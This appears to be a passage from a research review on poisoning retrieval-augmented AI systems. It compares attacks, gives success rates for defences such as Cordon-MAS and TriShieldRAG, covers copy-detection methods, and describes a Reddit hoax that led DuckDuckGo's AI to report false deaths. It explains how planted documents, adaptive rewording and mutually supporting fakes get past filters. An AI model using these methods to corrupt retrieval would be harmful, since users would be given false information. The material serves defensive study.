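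*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a document that describes invented events that would make the old answer obsolete, then adds invented endorsements of the new answer from a list of institutions, fifteen by default. A single report therefore appears to have many independent origins. The paper tests no defences, so AuthChain and CorruptRAG provide the nearest evidence of how a defence might handle this attack. The table gives attack success on Natural Questions in per cent, averaged over six models for the first three attacks.

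| Attack | No defence | TrustRAG | AstuteRAG | RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenialRAG | 78 | 42 | 50 | 14 |
| AuthChain | 69 | 42 | 41 | 16 |
| CorruptRAG | 75 | 61 | 38 | 15 |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91, across four small models | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage alone, did best against all three attacks. It was weaker on HotpotQA, where DenialRAG still succeeded 31 per cent of the time on average. One likely reason is that HotpotQA questions need facts from several genuine passages, while the planted document contains a complete answer, so reading passages separately favours the planted one.

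AstuteRAG's effect varied widely between models, which its averages don't show. It cut DenialRAG's success on Natural Questions from 69 to 8 per cent with GPT-5.2, but only from 89 to 77 with Mistral-7B, and with DeepSeek-V4 the rate rose from 60 to 62. GPT-5.2 may have answered these public questions from memory. If so, the 8 per cent wouldn't apply to recent news or a company's private files. TrustRAG's results varied less, from 26 to 53 per cent. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a filter for conflicts may be insufficient when the planted passage includes a reason to dismiss the conflict.

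Of two simpler measures, rewording the question before the search left DenialRAG's average success at 66 per cent, and telling the model to be sceptical of retrieved text reduced it to 46 per cent. The effect of the sceptical instruction varied by model. Success barely changed with Mistral-7B, at 86 per cent, but fell from 79 to 18 per cent with GPT-5-mini. Adding genuine passages hardly helped. With twenty passages instead of five, one of them still planted, and no other defence, the success rate rose from 89 to 93 per cent with Mistral-7B and fell from 88 to 83 per cent with Llama 3.1.

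These tests counted an attack as successful whenever the reply contained the false answer, even if the model mentioned it only to reject it, so some of the success rates may be too high. They also didn't measure how often each defence discarded true information.

Across all three question sets, DenialRAG succeeded 84 per cent of the time against four cheaper models and 53 per cent against four more advanced ones. GPT-5.5 was most vulnerable to CorruptRAG, which succeeded 76 per cent of the time on Natural Questions and 91 per cent on HotpotQA. A model can check DenialRAG's claim that everyone was always mistaken against what it learned in training, but its training can't settle CorruptRAG's claim that the answer has changed since.

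ToxicRAG's high figures call for more caution because Lu and colleagues tested small models on small samples of the usual collections. For Natural Questions, they mixed 100 planted documents, one per question, with only 115 to 127 genuine passages, and 47 per cent of what the system retrieved was planted. On MS-MARCO, with 9,139 genuine passages, the attack succeeded 61 to 63 per cent of the time. Asking for twenty-five supposed authorities instead of five made little difference, so the study doesn't establish how much the appearance of many authorities contributes.

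### Keeping the original text from the agent that answers

*Cordon-MAS* is based on the observation that a model can notice a contradiction and still repeat the false claim. When its designers told a model to look for contradictions between documents and ignore suspicious material, the model identified contradictions in its written reasoning, but attack success fell only from 34 to 24 per cent. Dong and colleagues found a similar problem in web search agents.

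Cordon-MAS therefore divides the work between four agents.

1. **Extract.** Only the first agent reads the retrieved documents. It turns their relevant facts into short records, each with a subject, a relation, an object and the document it came from.
2. **Audit.** The second agent sees the records but not the documents. It compares the claims and rejects those that look risky.
3. **Decide.** The third agent judges whether the remaining claims answer the question, fall short or conflict.
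4. **Write.** The fourth agent writes the answer from the approved claims alone, or the system declines to answer.

This removes a page's persuasive wording and any instructions hidden in it. The false claim itself can survive the first step, so the audit has to catch it. The audit uses the score

$$R = I(1-S)$$

$S$ is the share of claims about the same subject, from other documents, that agree with the one under review. $I$ measures how much the answer changes when the system leaves that claim out. The audit rejects a claim if its score $R$ exceeds 0.65 and approves it if $R$ is 0.45 or less. A claim with an influence of 0.9 and no support scores 0.9 and is rejected. If half the relevant claims in other documents agree with it, its score falls to 0.45 and it passes. A true claim that only one page reports gets the same score as an equally influential lie with no support.

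In the main test, the attacker planted one document per question, and the system retrieved ten. Averaged over five question sets, attack success was 27.5 per cent with no defence, 14.3 per cent with RobustRAG and 2.1 per cent with Cordon-MAS. It was 26.0 per cent with a version of TrustRAG that may differ from the original, and this version blocked a larger share of clean questions (27 per cent) than of poisoned ones (12 per cent).

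The 2.1 per cent figure comes from only 241 questions and may not hold in a larger sample. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, attack success was 2.0 per cent in the main sample and 26.5 per cent in a larger one. Part of the protection may also be accidental, because the first agent extracted claims from only 28 per cent of the planted documents that the system retrieved. A better extractor might pass on more false claims as well as more true ones.

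Cordon-MAS makes three or four model calls per question, takes 2.2 times as long as an undefended system and costs 2.8 times as much. The bigger drawback is that it often gives no answer. When there was no attack, it answered only 60 per cent of questions, and 40 per cent on HotpotQA, because the first agent handles each document separately and can't connect facts across them.

However, many of the missing answers would have been wrong. On the three question sets where the researchers checked correctness, Cordon-MAS answered about 56 per cent of all questions correctly, compared with 60 per cent for the undefended system. It gave wrong or partly wrong answers to about 12 per cent, compared with 40 per cent. Users who can look elsewhere after a refusal may therefore prefer Cordon-MAS.

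An attacker can defeat the audit by planting several documents that support one another. False claims supported this way got past the audit 70 per cent of the time and through the whole system 63 per cent of the time. The score $S$ counts agreeing documents without checking whether they have separate origins. Because it counts documents, the fifteen institutions in a single ToxicRAG document would give it no extra support, and two planted documents with one institution each would be more useful to the attacker.

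In another test, the researchers planted five documents that all presented the same false correction, and added a check of each claim's plausibility against the model's own knowledge. The attack succeeded on 26 per cent of SciFact questions, compared with 62 per cent for an undefended system. The attack never succeeded on Natural Questions, where the model was more likely to know the answer.

### Three layers that failed together

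If every filter has a weakness, a defender can use several so that an attacker must get past all of them. Mohanty and colleagues built TriShieldRAG, a three-layer system, on this principle. They published their results, including unfavorable ones, in July 2026.

1. **Screening.** The first layer examines each document on its own for signs of planting, such as repetitive wording or a copy of the user's question. It blocks a document that scores 0.5 or more out of 1.
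2. **Trust scoring.** The second layer scores each remaining passage and drops those below 0.35. The score is $0.45p + 0.35c + 0.20r$, where $p$ rates the passage's source, $c$ measures how many of its words also appear in the other passages, and $r$ is its relevance to the question.
3. **Voting.** Claude, Mistral Small and a small Llama model all read the surviving passages and answer. If at least two agree, the system accepts their answer. Otherwise it drops the third of the passages with the lowest trust scores, retrieves again and holds a second, final vote.

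The first two layers cost very little, while the third takes three model calls, or six if the vote fails.

TriShieldRAG reduced the success rate of PoisonedRAG's original planted texts from 79 to 1 per cent on Natural Questions and from 89 to 10 per cent on HotpotQA. The first layer accounted for nearly all of the reduction. Every planted text began with a copy of the question, which alone gave it a score of exactly 0.5, the minimum for blocking.

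Mohanty and colleagues then tested an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and shapes the content to pass it. This attacker removed the copied question from the false passages and gave them ordinary titles. All 500 planted texts for each of the three collections got past the first layer. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 62 per cent of the time against TriShieldRAG and about 56 per cent with no defence. On HotpotQA, the rates were 85 and 86 per cent. The changes weakened the attack against an undefended system, where it had previously succeeded 79 per cent of the time, but they also made the defence ineffective.

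The attacker needed no technical skill or access to the search system. Zou and colleagues had already shown that PoisonedRAG often works without the copied question, so a defence that depends on finding that question was likely to fail.

### How much poison the trust score tolerates

The second layer's consistency measure, $c$, relies on genuine passages outnumbering planted ones in the retrieved set. Mohanty and colleagues first reasoned that it would work until planted passages made up half the set. When they tested this on Natural Questions, planted passages began to score higher than genuine ones at a share of 0.21. Separate measurements on two halves of the questions gave 0.209 and 0.219.

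The score is based on shared words, while the earlier count was of documents. Texts written to support the same false claim repeat much of the same vocabulary, so they dominate the word count before they are a majority. One planted text among five passages is a share of 0.20, which is almost at the limit.

The limit was 0.25 on HotpotQA and 0.56 on MS-MARCO, whose short web extracts contain a lot of stock wording and so resemble each other more. Mohanty and colleagues tried to predict the limit from the average word overlap within each kind of text, but rejected their formula because it gave a value below 0.21 for MS-MARCO instead of 0.56. A defender would have to measure the limit for each collection, and an attacker who wrote in a different style could change it.

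Faster searching can also push a system over the limit. Systems with large indices usually search only the parts most likely to contain a match, so they miss some genuine passages. At the fastest setting tested, the search found only 72 per cent of the passages that a full search would return. Mohanty and colleagues estimate that one planted text among five then has an effective share of about 0.26, rather than 0.2.

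They chose the five passages directly and varied how many were planted, to see how the second and third layers behave as the share of planted passages rises. The table shows the results for 100 questions from Natural Questions. Agreement is the average share of the panel, weighted by trust, that supported the leading answer. The last column counts the questions on which the retry threw out a genuine passage.

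| Planted texts out of five | Attacker's answer given | Agreement among models | Genuine passage thrown out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

Staying below the limit does not guarantee safety, since one planted text still succeeded on 13 questions. The retry did the most damage when there was no attack. The three models sometimes worded the same fact differently, and the system treated this as disagreement and discarded good evidence.

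Mohanty and colleagues explain the poor result on Natural Questions as a chain of failures in which the trust score ranks planted texts above genuine ones, the models disagree, and the retry then removes the genuine passages. Their counts don't fit this explanation well, because with three or more planted texts the retry never removed a genuine passage. The extra six points of attack success may have another cause, and they didn't appear on HotpotQA. On both collections, the last two layers gave no measurable protection.

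The defenses failed even though the test labelled the planted documents as poisoned, which lowered their source rating $p$ and put their trust scores 0.18 below those of ordinary documents. This advantage is unrealistic because a defender who could label documents this accurately could delete the poisoned ones.

### Why models from different vendors agree on a false answer

Mohanty and colleagues chose models from three companies, hoping that different training would lead to different mistakes. But the models agreed most when all five passages were false and almost every answer was wrong. Agreement was almost as high, at 0.94, when every passage was genuine, and it was lowest when the passages were mixed. This does not quite fit the paper's description of agreement as anti-correlated with correctness. Agreement measures how consistent the passages are, and a completely false set can be as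 consistent as a completely true one.

Like Dietrich and List's jurors, the models all see the same evidence, so differences in their training may correct misreadings but not errors in the passages themselves. A second vote doesn't solve this either, because the system holds one only when the models disagree, and they rarely disagree under a complete attack.

On several questions, the two smaller models outvoted Claude even though it had answered correctly or pointed out that the passages contradicted each other. Mohanty and colleagues gave the more trusted model more weight in the vote, which reduced the majority's share in such cases from 0.67 to 0.55, below the threshold of 0.66. The system then retrieved passages again, but the final answers didn't improve.

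Mohanty and colleagues conclude that independence comes from isolating passages, and that using a variety of vendors can't replace isolation. They didn't test isolation themselves, but Zhurekbay and colleagues' results support part of the argument. With one planted document among five passages, the same six models gave DenialRAG's false answer 78 per cent of the time when they read the passages together and 14 per cent when RobustRAG separated them. TriShieldRAG's panel did about as well with one planted text, at 13 per cent, but it faced a less effective attack and had the labels to help it, so the comparison isn't fair.

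Reading passages separately can preserve only the independence they already have. If one attacker wrote all five passages, an agent that read them separately would get the same false answer five times.

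## Detecting that several reports share one origin

If a system recognised that one attacker had written five of its passages, it could count them as one source. Shared wording is the easiest clue to check. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested how well a program that compares wording finds copies in real news, and whether removing them protects a language model.

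### How a program finds near-copies

The program works through a collection of articles in five steps.

1. It cuts each article into overlapping runs of five words, called shingles. "The council closed the factory on Monday" contains three, the first of which is "the council closed the factory".
2. It gives each shingle a number that is effectively random but always the same for the same five words, and keeps only the article's smallest number. It repeats this with 64 different numberings, so that 64 numbers represent the whole article. Andrei Broder published this method, called MinHash, in 1997.
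3. It sorts the articles by parts of their lists of numbers and compares only articles that match in some part. Comparing every pair among 200,000 articles would take about 20 billion comparisons.
4. It links two articles from different outlets if their numbers suggest a Jaccard overlap of at least 0.6, which means that they share at least 60 per cent of all their different shingles.
5. It joins linked pairs into chains. If A is linked to B and B to C, all three belong to one chain.

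MinHash works because the smallest number among the shingles of two articles is equally likely to belong to any of those shingles. The articles' smallest numbers match if that shingle appears in both articles and differ if it appears in only one. The chance of a match therefore equals the Jaccard overlap, so two articles with an overlap of 0.6 should match on about 38 of the 64 numbers.

A shortened copy of an article will usually still meet the threshold, but a copy with scattered word changes may not. Removing the last 30 per cent of an article leaves an overlap of about 0.7 with the original. Each changed word can alter five shingles, so changing one word in twenty, or fifteen evenly spaced words in a 300-word article, brings the overlap just below 0.6.

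### One news article in five

Metales and colleagues ran the program on 200,000 English articles from 6,877 outlets, drawn at random from a public archive for 2017 to 2019. It linked 18.9 per cent of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28 per cent of the archive and must have left out many copies. Most of the 12,243 chains of linked articles covered two outlets, but 165 covered more than ten. The earliest article in a chain was most often on the site of a news agency or one of its clients.

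To find out why articles matched, the researchers classified 150 of the linked pairs.

| Reason for the match | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both outlets ran the same news-agency story | 52 |
| The outlets have the same owner and share articles | 40 |
| Both outlets licensed the same other material, such as a column | 22 |
| Both outlets reproduced the same press release | 8 |
| One outlet republished the other's article | 1 |
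| The program made a mistake | 27 |

All 27 mistakes came from standard text, such as login pages and paywall notices. When the researchers deleted every line that appeared in at least twenty articles, the share of correct links in this sample rose from 82 to 97 per cent, though seven correct links were also lost. The overall figure stayed at 18.9 per cent. An AI assistant drafted the classifications, but two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs without seeing its drafts and agreed every time on whether both articles shared a source.

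To measure how many copies the program misses, the researchers edited 200 articles the way a newspaper might edit agency copy, removing the credit, the first line and the last 30 per cent. The program linked 92 per cent of the edited versions to their originals. The researchers then had three language models rewrite the same articles while keeping every fact, name and number, and the program linked none of the 600 rewrites to their originals. Since the survey's articles date from before machine rewriting became cheap, its figure of 18.9 per cent is weak evidence of how common such copies are now.

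### Why shared mistakes reveal copying

An older method compares what sources claim and ignores their wording. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) developed it in *Integrating Conflicting Data* to combine databases that disagree. They reasoned that two careful sources will often agree because both are right, but will seldom make the same unusual mistake unless one copied the other.

Suppose two websites list the opening years of several hundred museums. Each site is wrong about one museum in ten, and each museum has ten equally likely wrong years. If one site copies, it takes 80 per cent of its entries from the other and researches the rest.

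| What the sites say about a museum | Chance if they work separately | Chance if one copies | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both give the right year | 0.810 | 0.882 | 1.09 |
| Both give the same wrong year | 0.001 | 0.080 | 80 |
| They give different years | 0.189 | 0.038 | 0.2 |

If one pair of sites in ten involves copying, a single shared mistake raises the probability of copying from 10 to 90 per cent, while a shared correct answer raises it only to 11. For a shared mistake, the ratio in the last column is

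$$\frac{cn}{\varepsilon} + (1-c)$$

where $c$ is the share of entries copied, $n$ the number of possible wrong answers and $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) each site's error rate. The ratio is large when mistakes are rare and there are many ways to be wrong. It is much smaller for a popular misconception, which two sites could easily pick up separately.

It isn't known at first which answers are mistakes, so the method starts with a rough estimate of the true answers. It uses this to estimate each source's accuracy and how likely that source is to be copying others, then gives likely copiers less weight. It updates the estimate of the true answers and repeats the process until the results settle. The method needs sources that answer many of the same questions, as catalogues do. A single page about a single event provides almost no usable data.

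### Checking for new names and figures

Metales and colleagues' own test can work with just two articles. It assumes that a journalist who reports an event separately will usually find something new, such as another witness or a different figure, whereas a rewrite mostly repeats the details of the original. If $o$ is the earlier report and $r$ the later one, the novelty of $r$ is

$$N(r \mid o) = \frac{|E(r) \setminus E(o)|}{|E(r)|}$$

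A later report's novelty is the share of its names, places, dates, amounts and quotations that the earlier report lacks. This is $|E(r) \setminus E(o)| / |E(r)|$, where $E(r)$ and $E(o)$ are the sets of these items in the later and earlier reports. If the later report has eight such items and six also appear in the earlier one, its novelty is $2/8$, or 0.25. A report counts as a copy under this test if its novelty is below 0.4.

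The researchers also collected pairs of articles about the same event from different outlets and labelled them by hand. They agreed that 100 pairs were independent and that 63 had a common source, such as a press release that both journalists had reworked.

| Later report | Median novelty | Share treated as copies |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten by the model phi4 | 0.21 | 91% |
| Rewritten by phi4 with invented details | 0.31 | 74% |
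| A journalist's reworking of a shared source | 0.57 | 17% |
| Independent report | 0.68 | 1% |

Plain machine rewrites had lower novelty than independent reports in 98 or 99 per cent of possible pairings, depending on the model that wrote the rewrite. A standard comparison of word frequencies separated the two about as well. Invented details weakened the test because it can't distinguish a made-up witness from a real one. Including quotations weakened it further, since an attacker can invent those too.

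The 17 per cent figure matters more for ordinary news. A journalist who reworks a press release usually adds some names and figures, so the article resembles independent reporting even if the disputed claim came straight from the release. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would catch 30 per cent of these articles, but it would also treat 5 per cent of independent reports as copies. The five-word program distinguished the two groups better because some reworked articles keep long passages from their source.

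The test also doesn't compare what articles say about the people they name. "The minister confirmed the closure" and "the minister denied the closure" contain the same items, so the test can count a denial as a copy of the claim. A system that then keeps only the earliest report could discard the correction and show the error.

### Showing a model one report from each chain

Metales and colleagues tested whether removing copies helps, using a simulation of a small language model that keeps learning from the news. A second model, the judge, read the reports of each claim and decided whether the first could learn it. Each run contained 500 true claims and 171 lies, and every lie appeared in one original report and ten exact copies. The judge saw either all the reports, up to ten, or only the earliest from each chain of copies. The simulation assumed that the program would miss 8 per cent of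 copies, as it had with the edited articles. The table shows the percentage of claims that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Lies, all reports | Lies, one per chain | Truths, all reports | Truths, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 56 | 35 | 28 | 24 |
| phi4 | 57 | 33 | 51 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75 | 65 | 85 | 84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63 | 47 | 69 | 67 |

Removing copied reports reduced acceptance of lies by 10 to 24 percentage points and acceptance of truths by at most 4.2 points. Gemini Flash benefited least because it usually accepted a claim after one report.

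So many lies remained partly because a single missed copy looks like a second source. With ten copies, the chance of missing at least one is $1-0.92^{10}$, or 57 per cent, so accepting any claim found in two chains would also be unsafe.

Phi4 accepted 67 per cent of the lies backed by reworded copies, with or without the five-word program. Adding the novelty test reduced this to 41 per cent, assuming its misses were independent of each other. To check that assumption, the researchers made ten rewrites of each of twenty articles. The test missed 6 per cent of the rewrites, all from three of the articles. When misses were clustered this way, the test removed every extra copy of most lies, and phi4 accepted only 20 per cent of the lies.

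In the last experiment, the researchers inserted a true or false claim into each of 15,084 real news articles, then ran both detectors on them. The attacks used real reprints, plain machine rewrites, rewrites with invented details, or two sources that coordinated on a lie without copying each other. The figures are again percentages accepted.

| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
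|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies in reprints | 57 | 9 | 56 | 7 |
| Lies in rewrites | 67 | 14 | 62 | 9 |
| Lies in rewrites with invented details | 67 | 34 | 62 | 25 |
| Lies from two coordinated sources | 62 | 61 | 30 | 30 |
| True claims | 51 | 49 | 34 | 24 |

The result for reprints is partly circular, because the researchers found the reprints with the same five-word program. The results for rewrites don't have this problem. However, the judges read only each outlet's name and the inserted sentence, so the experiment tests the detectors on real articles but doesn't show how a judge would react to a full story.

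Removing copies hardly affected phi4's acceptance of true claims, but Llama 3.2's fell by 10 points, a loss of about three in ten of the true claims it had accepted before. Repetition had been leading it to accept true claims as well as false ones. When the false claims came from coordinated sources, Llama accepted as many of them as before but fewer true ones, so the share of its accepted claims that were false rose from 23 to 30 per cent. The detectors mistakenly merged independent reports in only 12 of 1,038 chains.

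### Sources that coordinate without copying

The detectors merged about 1 per cent of the coordinated sources, roughly the same rate as for honest, independent sources. People who agree on a lie can each write their own account with different details, so there is no copying to detect. Bara's proof that text alone is not enough to determine where reports came from applies directly to this case.

A hoax on the discussion site Reddit combined coordination with copying. Dellinger (2026) reported on 25 June 2026, in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, that AI answers from the search engine DuckDuckGo falsely stated that JD Vance had died of rabies and that Donald Trump had caught it from him and died too. Dellinger blames this partly on the AI's poor handling of several sources and partly on a coordinated campaign by r/poisonai, a Reddit group that invents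 stories to mislead AI systems. Gray (2026) reports in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* that the group began in January and had 46,000 followers by August.

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that DuckDuckGo's AI cited a false article from a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report when it said that Trump and Vance had died. The ABC report was about a real rabies case in Ohio and mentioned neither man, according to Gândul's Romanian news story *Funcția AI a DuckDuckGo spune utilizatorilor că Trump și Vance au murit*. Members of a group had posted dozens of messages presenting Vance's death as fact. WKNA49, which imitates a local newsroom, took several of its stories from the group's jokes.

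Copy detection would probably have helped little. Dozens of people can post the same made-up claim in their own words, and a site that turns their posts into an article reworks the text in a way that the novelty test usually misses. A detector would have been right to count the ABC report as a separate source, but the report didn't support the claim. A system therefore also has to check that each report states the claim before counting it.

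A second index might not have helped either. Gândul reports that the Brave browser's assistant also repeated the hoax. Brave and DuckDuckGo appear to use different indices, so the false story had probably reached both.

Some news reports of the hoax also share an origin. The A.V. Club's *Pranksters successfully trick DuckDuckGo's AI into telling people Trump died of rabies* and Dellinger both credit the technology site Futurism, so they add little independent evidence that the hoax happened. DuckDuckGo separately confirmed it, saying that its system had been "deliberately tricked" and that it had fixed the result.

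Comparing different accounts' mistakes might expose some coordinated groups. Members of r/poisonai also claimed that blue whales are orange and that watering a brick can make a house grow. If two accounts made both claims, these unusual errors could link them even if neither had copied the other. But this requires a history of posts from each account, so it wouldn't work on a group that opened new accounts for every lie.

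## Whether language models count origins or copies

Copy detectors miss some copies, so a model will sometimes read several reports that all come from one source. Metales and colleagues tested whether four models treat such reports as separate evidence. They used 80 lies about invented people, which the models could not check against their training. Each lie was one sentence of the form "Ta Tasken was born in the city of Lima". A report consisted of that sentence and the name of an invented newspaper, and the model had to answer "True" or "False".

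Without a report, the models accepted at most 1 per cent of the lies. They accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as lies, because they had no way to tell them apart. The percentages below therefore show how strongly the reports persuaded each model, not how well it detects lies.

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
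| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three identical, from three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Ten identical, from ten outlets | 44 | 50 | 100 | 85 |
| Three identical, from one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Three in different words, from three outlets | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Three identical, with a note that they share one source | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |
| Three identical, with a table of original sources | 42 | 88 | 49 | 1 |

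Llama 3.2 and phi4 clearly treated copies as confirmation. Three reprints changed Llama's answer from "False" to "True" on 52 of the 80 lies, and never from "True" to "False". Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly everything after one report, so copies could hardly raise its acceptance rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64 to 76 per cent, but this could be chance.

The models also differed in what they treated as a separate source. Llama 3.2 responded to the outlets' names and accepted none of the lies when all three copies came from one newspaper. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to wording and accepted every lie that appeared in three different phrasings. An attacker can supply different names and phrasings cheaply, with a few web domains and a model to rewrite the text. Well-known names didn't make the models more likely to accept the lies. When identical text appeared under Reuters,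 AP and BBC News, phi4's acceptance fell to 55 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 50, perhaps because word-for-word agreement between rivals looks suspicious.

Ten copies persuaded the two small models less than three copies did, which is odd. Some of phi4's answers ran past the length limit before reaching a verdict, but excluding those raises its acceptance rate only from 50 to 61 per cent. Prompt length doesn't explain phi4's drop either, because the model accepted 93 per cent when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports.

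The researchers also offered "Unsure" as an answer, because forcing a choice between "True" and "False" might have exaggerated the effect. After one report, phi4 chose "Unsure" for 68 per cent of the lies. After three copies of the report, it answered "True" for 96 per cent. Repeated copies can therefore lead an agent to act when it would otherwise have waited for more evidence.

Knowledge from training gives models some protection against false claims. When the claims concerned facts the models already knew, three copies raised phi4's acceptance from 7 to 24 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 6 to 16 per cent. But the same resistance also leads models to reject most genuine updates to known facts. After three copies, phi4 accepted 20 per cent of these updates and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 11 per cent.

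### Telling a model that the reports share a source

According to the note in the table, all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. A reader who used the note correctly would treat three copies like one report. Llama 3.2 and phi4 showed no significant change. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every lie, although it had accepted 64 per cent of them based on a single report with no note. It also rejected every true claim about invented people. Metales and colleagues conclude that it treated the note as a warning instead of using it to count sources. When it could answer "Unsure", it did so every time, which is easier to defend than rejecting every claim.

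Gemini 2.5 Pro also responded to notes selectively. A note describing three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story cut its acceptance from 100 to 36 per cent, while a false note describing three copies as independent didn't significantly raise acceptance in any model. A table listing each report's original source, with no instruction, worked better than the note for Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but neither the table nor the note affected phi4.

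All four models are small or more than a year old, and the experiment tested them on single sentences, not articles. It shows that language models can make the mistake of counting copies, but it doesn't measure how common this mistake is among current models.

### Cases with an exact right answer

Many reports share a source but still add information, as when two journalists interview the same witness. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested current models on artificial cases of this kind, in which a short program can calculate the right answer.

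Each case concerns a hidden fact that is either yes or no.

1. The prompt gives the probability of "yes" before any evidence: 25, 50 or 75 per cent.
2. Two sources each form a view of the fact, which may be wrong.
3. Each source issues three reports. A report repeats the source's view, except that a random error sometimes reverses it.
4. The model reads all six reports and gives its probability that the answer is "yes".

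Each report is right 65 per cent of the time, but the dependence $\delta$ varies. This is the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source. At $\delta = 0$, errors arise separately in each report. At $\delta = 1$, they all come from the source's view, so its second and third reports only repeat the first. The prompt gives all these numbers and identifies the source of every report, so the model has enough information to calculate the right probability.

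The next table gives the true weight of three agreeing reports from one source, measured in independent reports.

| Dependence $\delta$ | Added by the second report | Added by the third report | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The effective-number formula, which applies to averages, gives similar totals of 1.88 and 1.36 for the two middle rows.

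Shao and colleagues measured a model's error as

$$(q-b)^2$$

where $q$ is the model's probability and $b$ the correct one. They averaged this over the cases, giving more weight to patterns of reports that would occur more often. The result is zero for a model that is always exactly right. It also equals the model's avoidable loss on the Brier score, a standard penalty for probability forecasts that squares the distance between the forecast and what happened.

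### When counting each source once makes answers worse

The researchers then added an instruction to use only each source's earliest report and ignore the rest. Suppose "yes" and "no" start out equally likely and all six reports say "yes". If the reports are independent, the correct probability of "yes" is

$$\frac{0.65^6}{0.65^6+0.35^6} \approx 0.976$$

Counting each source once leaves two reports, and the same calculation with a power of 2 gives 0.775, with a squared error of about 0.040. At full dependence, 0.775 is the correct answer, and the model that counts all six reports is wrong.

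Each model answered 2,976 cases, split equally among the four levels of dependence. The table shows average error without and then with the instruction.

| Model | $\delta=0$ | $\delta=0.3$ | $\delta=0.6$ | $\delta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 → 0.044 | 0 → 0.023 | 0 → 0.012 | 0 → 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 → 0.044 | 0 → 0.023 | 0 → 0.012 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.014 → 0.043 | 0.019 → 0.025 | 0.022 → 0.013 | 0.031 → 0.001 |

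Before they were given the instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched the correct probability to within 0.001 in nearly all of the 2,976 cases (2,974 for one model and 2,975 for the other). They then followed the instruction just as exactly in all 2,976 cases, which made them discard evidence they had been using correctly. An error of 0.044 corresponds to a typical gap of about 21 percentage points between the model's probability and the correct one.

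Claude Haiku 5.5 had the fault that the instruction is meant to correct. At full dependence, it gave three agreeing reports from one source a weight of about 2.9 instead of 1, and the instruction removed nearly all of its error. At low dependence, the instruction increased its error. A fourth model, GPT-6 Luna, tended to stay near the starting probability and mostly didn't follow the instruction, yet its error at zero dependence fell from 0.079 to 0.065. How closely a model follows such an instruction is therefore a poor test of whether the instruction helps, since at zero dependence error rose most for the two models that followed it most closely and fell for the one that followed it least.

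A gentler note explained that a copy or rewording adds nothing, that different original reports from one source may add something, and that the model should avoid giving them too much or too little weight. This note never increased any of the four models' error by more than 0.0002 at any level of dependence, but it reduced Haiku's error at full dependence by only 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the strict instruction.

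Taking the majority of each source's reports as its single vote would be better than the strict rule, which takes the earliest report. It would produce an error of 0.019 at zero dependence, compared with 0.045 for the strict rule, and it is never worse at the other levels of dependence. Using the earliest report also lets whoever controls the order in which reports arrive decide the source's vote.

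These results overstate how well the strongest models would handle real web pages, which don't come with stated reliabilities and correlations. In a follow-up that described dependence only in words, Opus matched the fully informed answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435. Both had matched it in all 998 before. Not all of the differences are mistakes, since the models no longer had the numbers.

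Different settings may also partly explain the gap between the stronger and weaker models. Opus and Sol could reason before answering, while the researchers had switched reasoning off for Haiku and Luna. When a different prompt told the models not to show their reasoning, Haiku's near-exact answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. A business that turns reasoning off to save money may also weaken the model's ability to recognise repeated evidence.

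### Recognising a shared origin without using it

One clinical trial often leads to several papers, so many medical reports are distinct but not independent. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models count the trials or the papers. In one case, about the migraine drug erenumab, the model starts with the main paper from the STRIVE trial. A later paper reanalyses the STRIVE patients, and another reports a separate trial, ARISE.

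The researchers asked two kinds of question in separate sessions. In one, the model saw both later papers and had to pick the one from an independent trial. In the other, it saw the main paper and one later paper, judged the drug's effect, and stated whether the evidence included independent corroboration.

GPT-5.5 picked the independent trial in all ten attempts, for erenumab and for two similar cases about asthma and kidney disease. But when it judged the evidence, it marked the second paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all fifteen attempts. It handled exact repeats correctly in all 45 attempts, so simple duplicates didn't cause the problem. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3-8B, made the same mistake in cases where they had also recognised the shared trial.

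A second paper from the same trial can justify more confidence, but it is not an independent source. If a system requires two independent sources before acting, mislabeling the second paper as independent would let a single trial meet that requirement.

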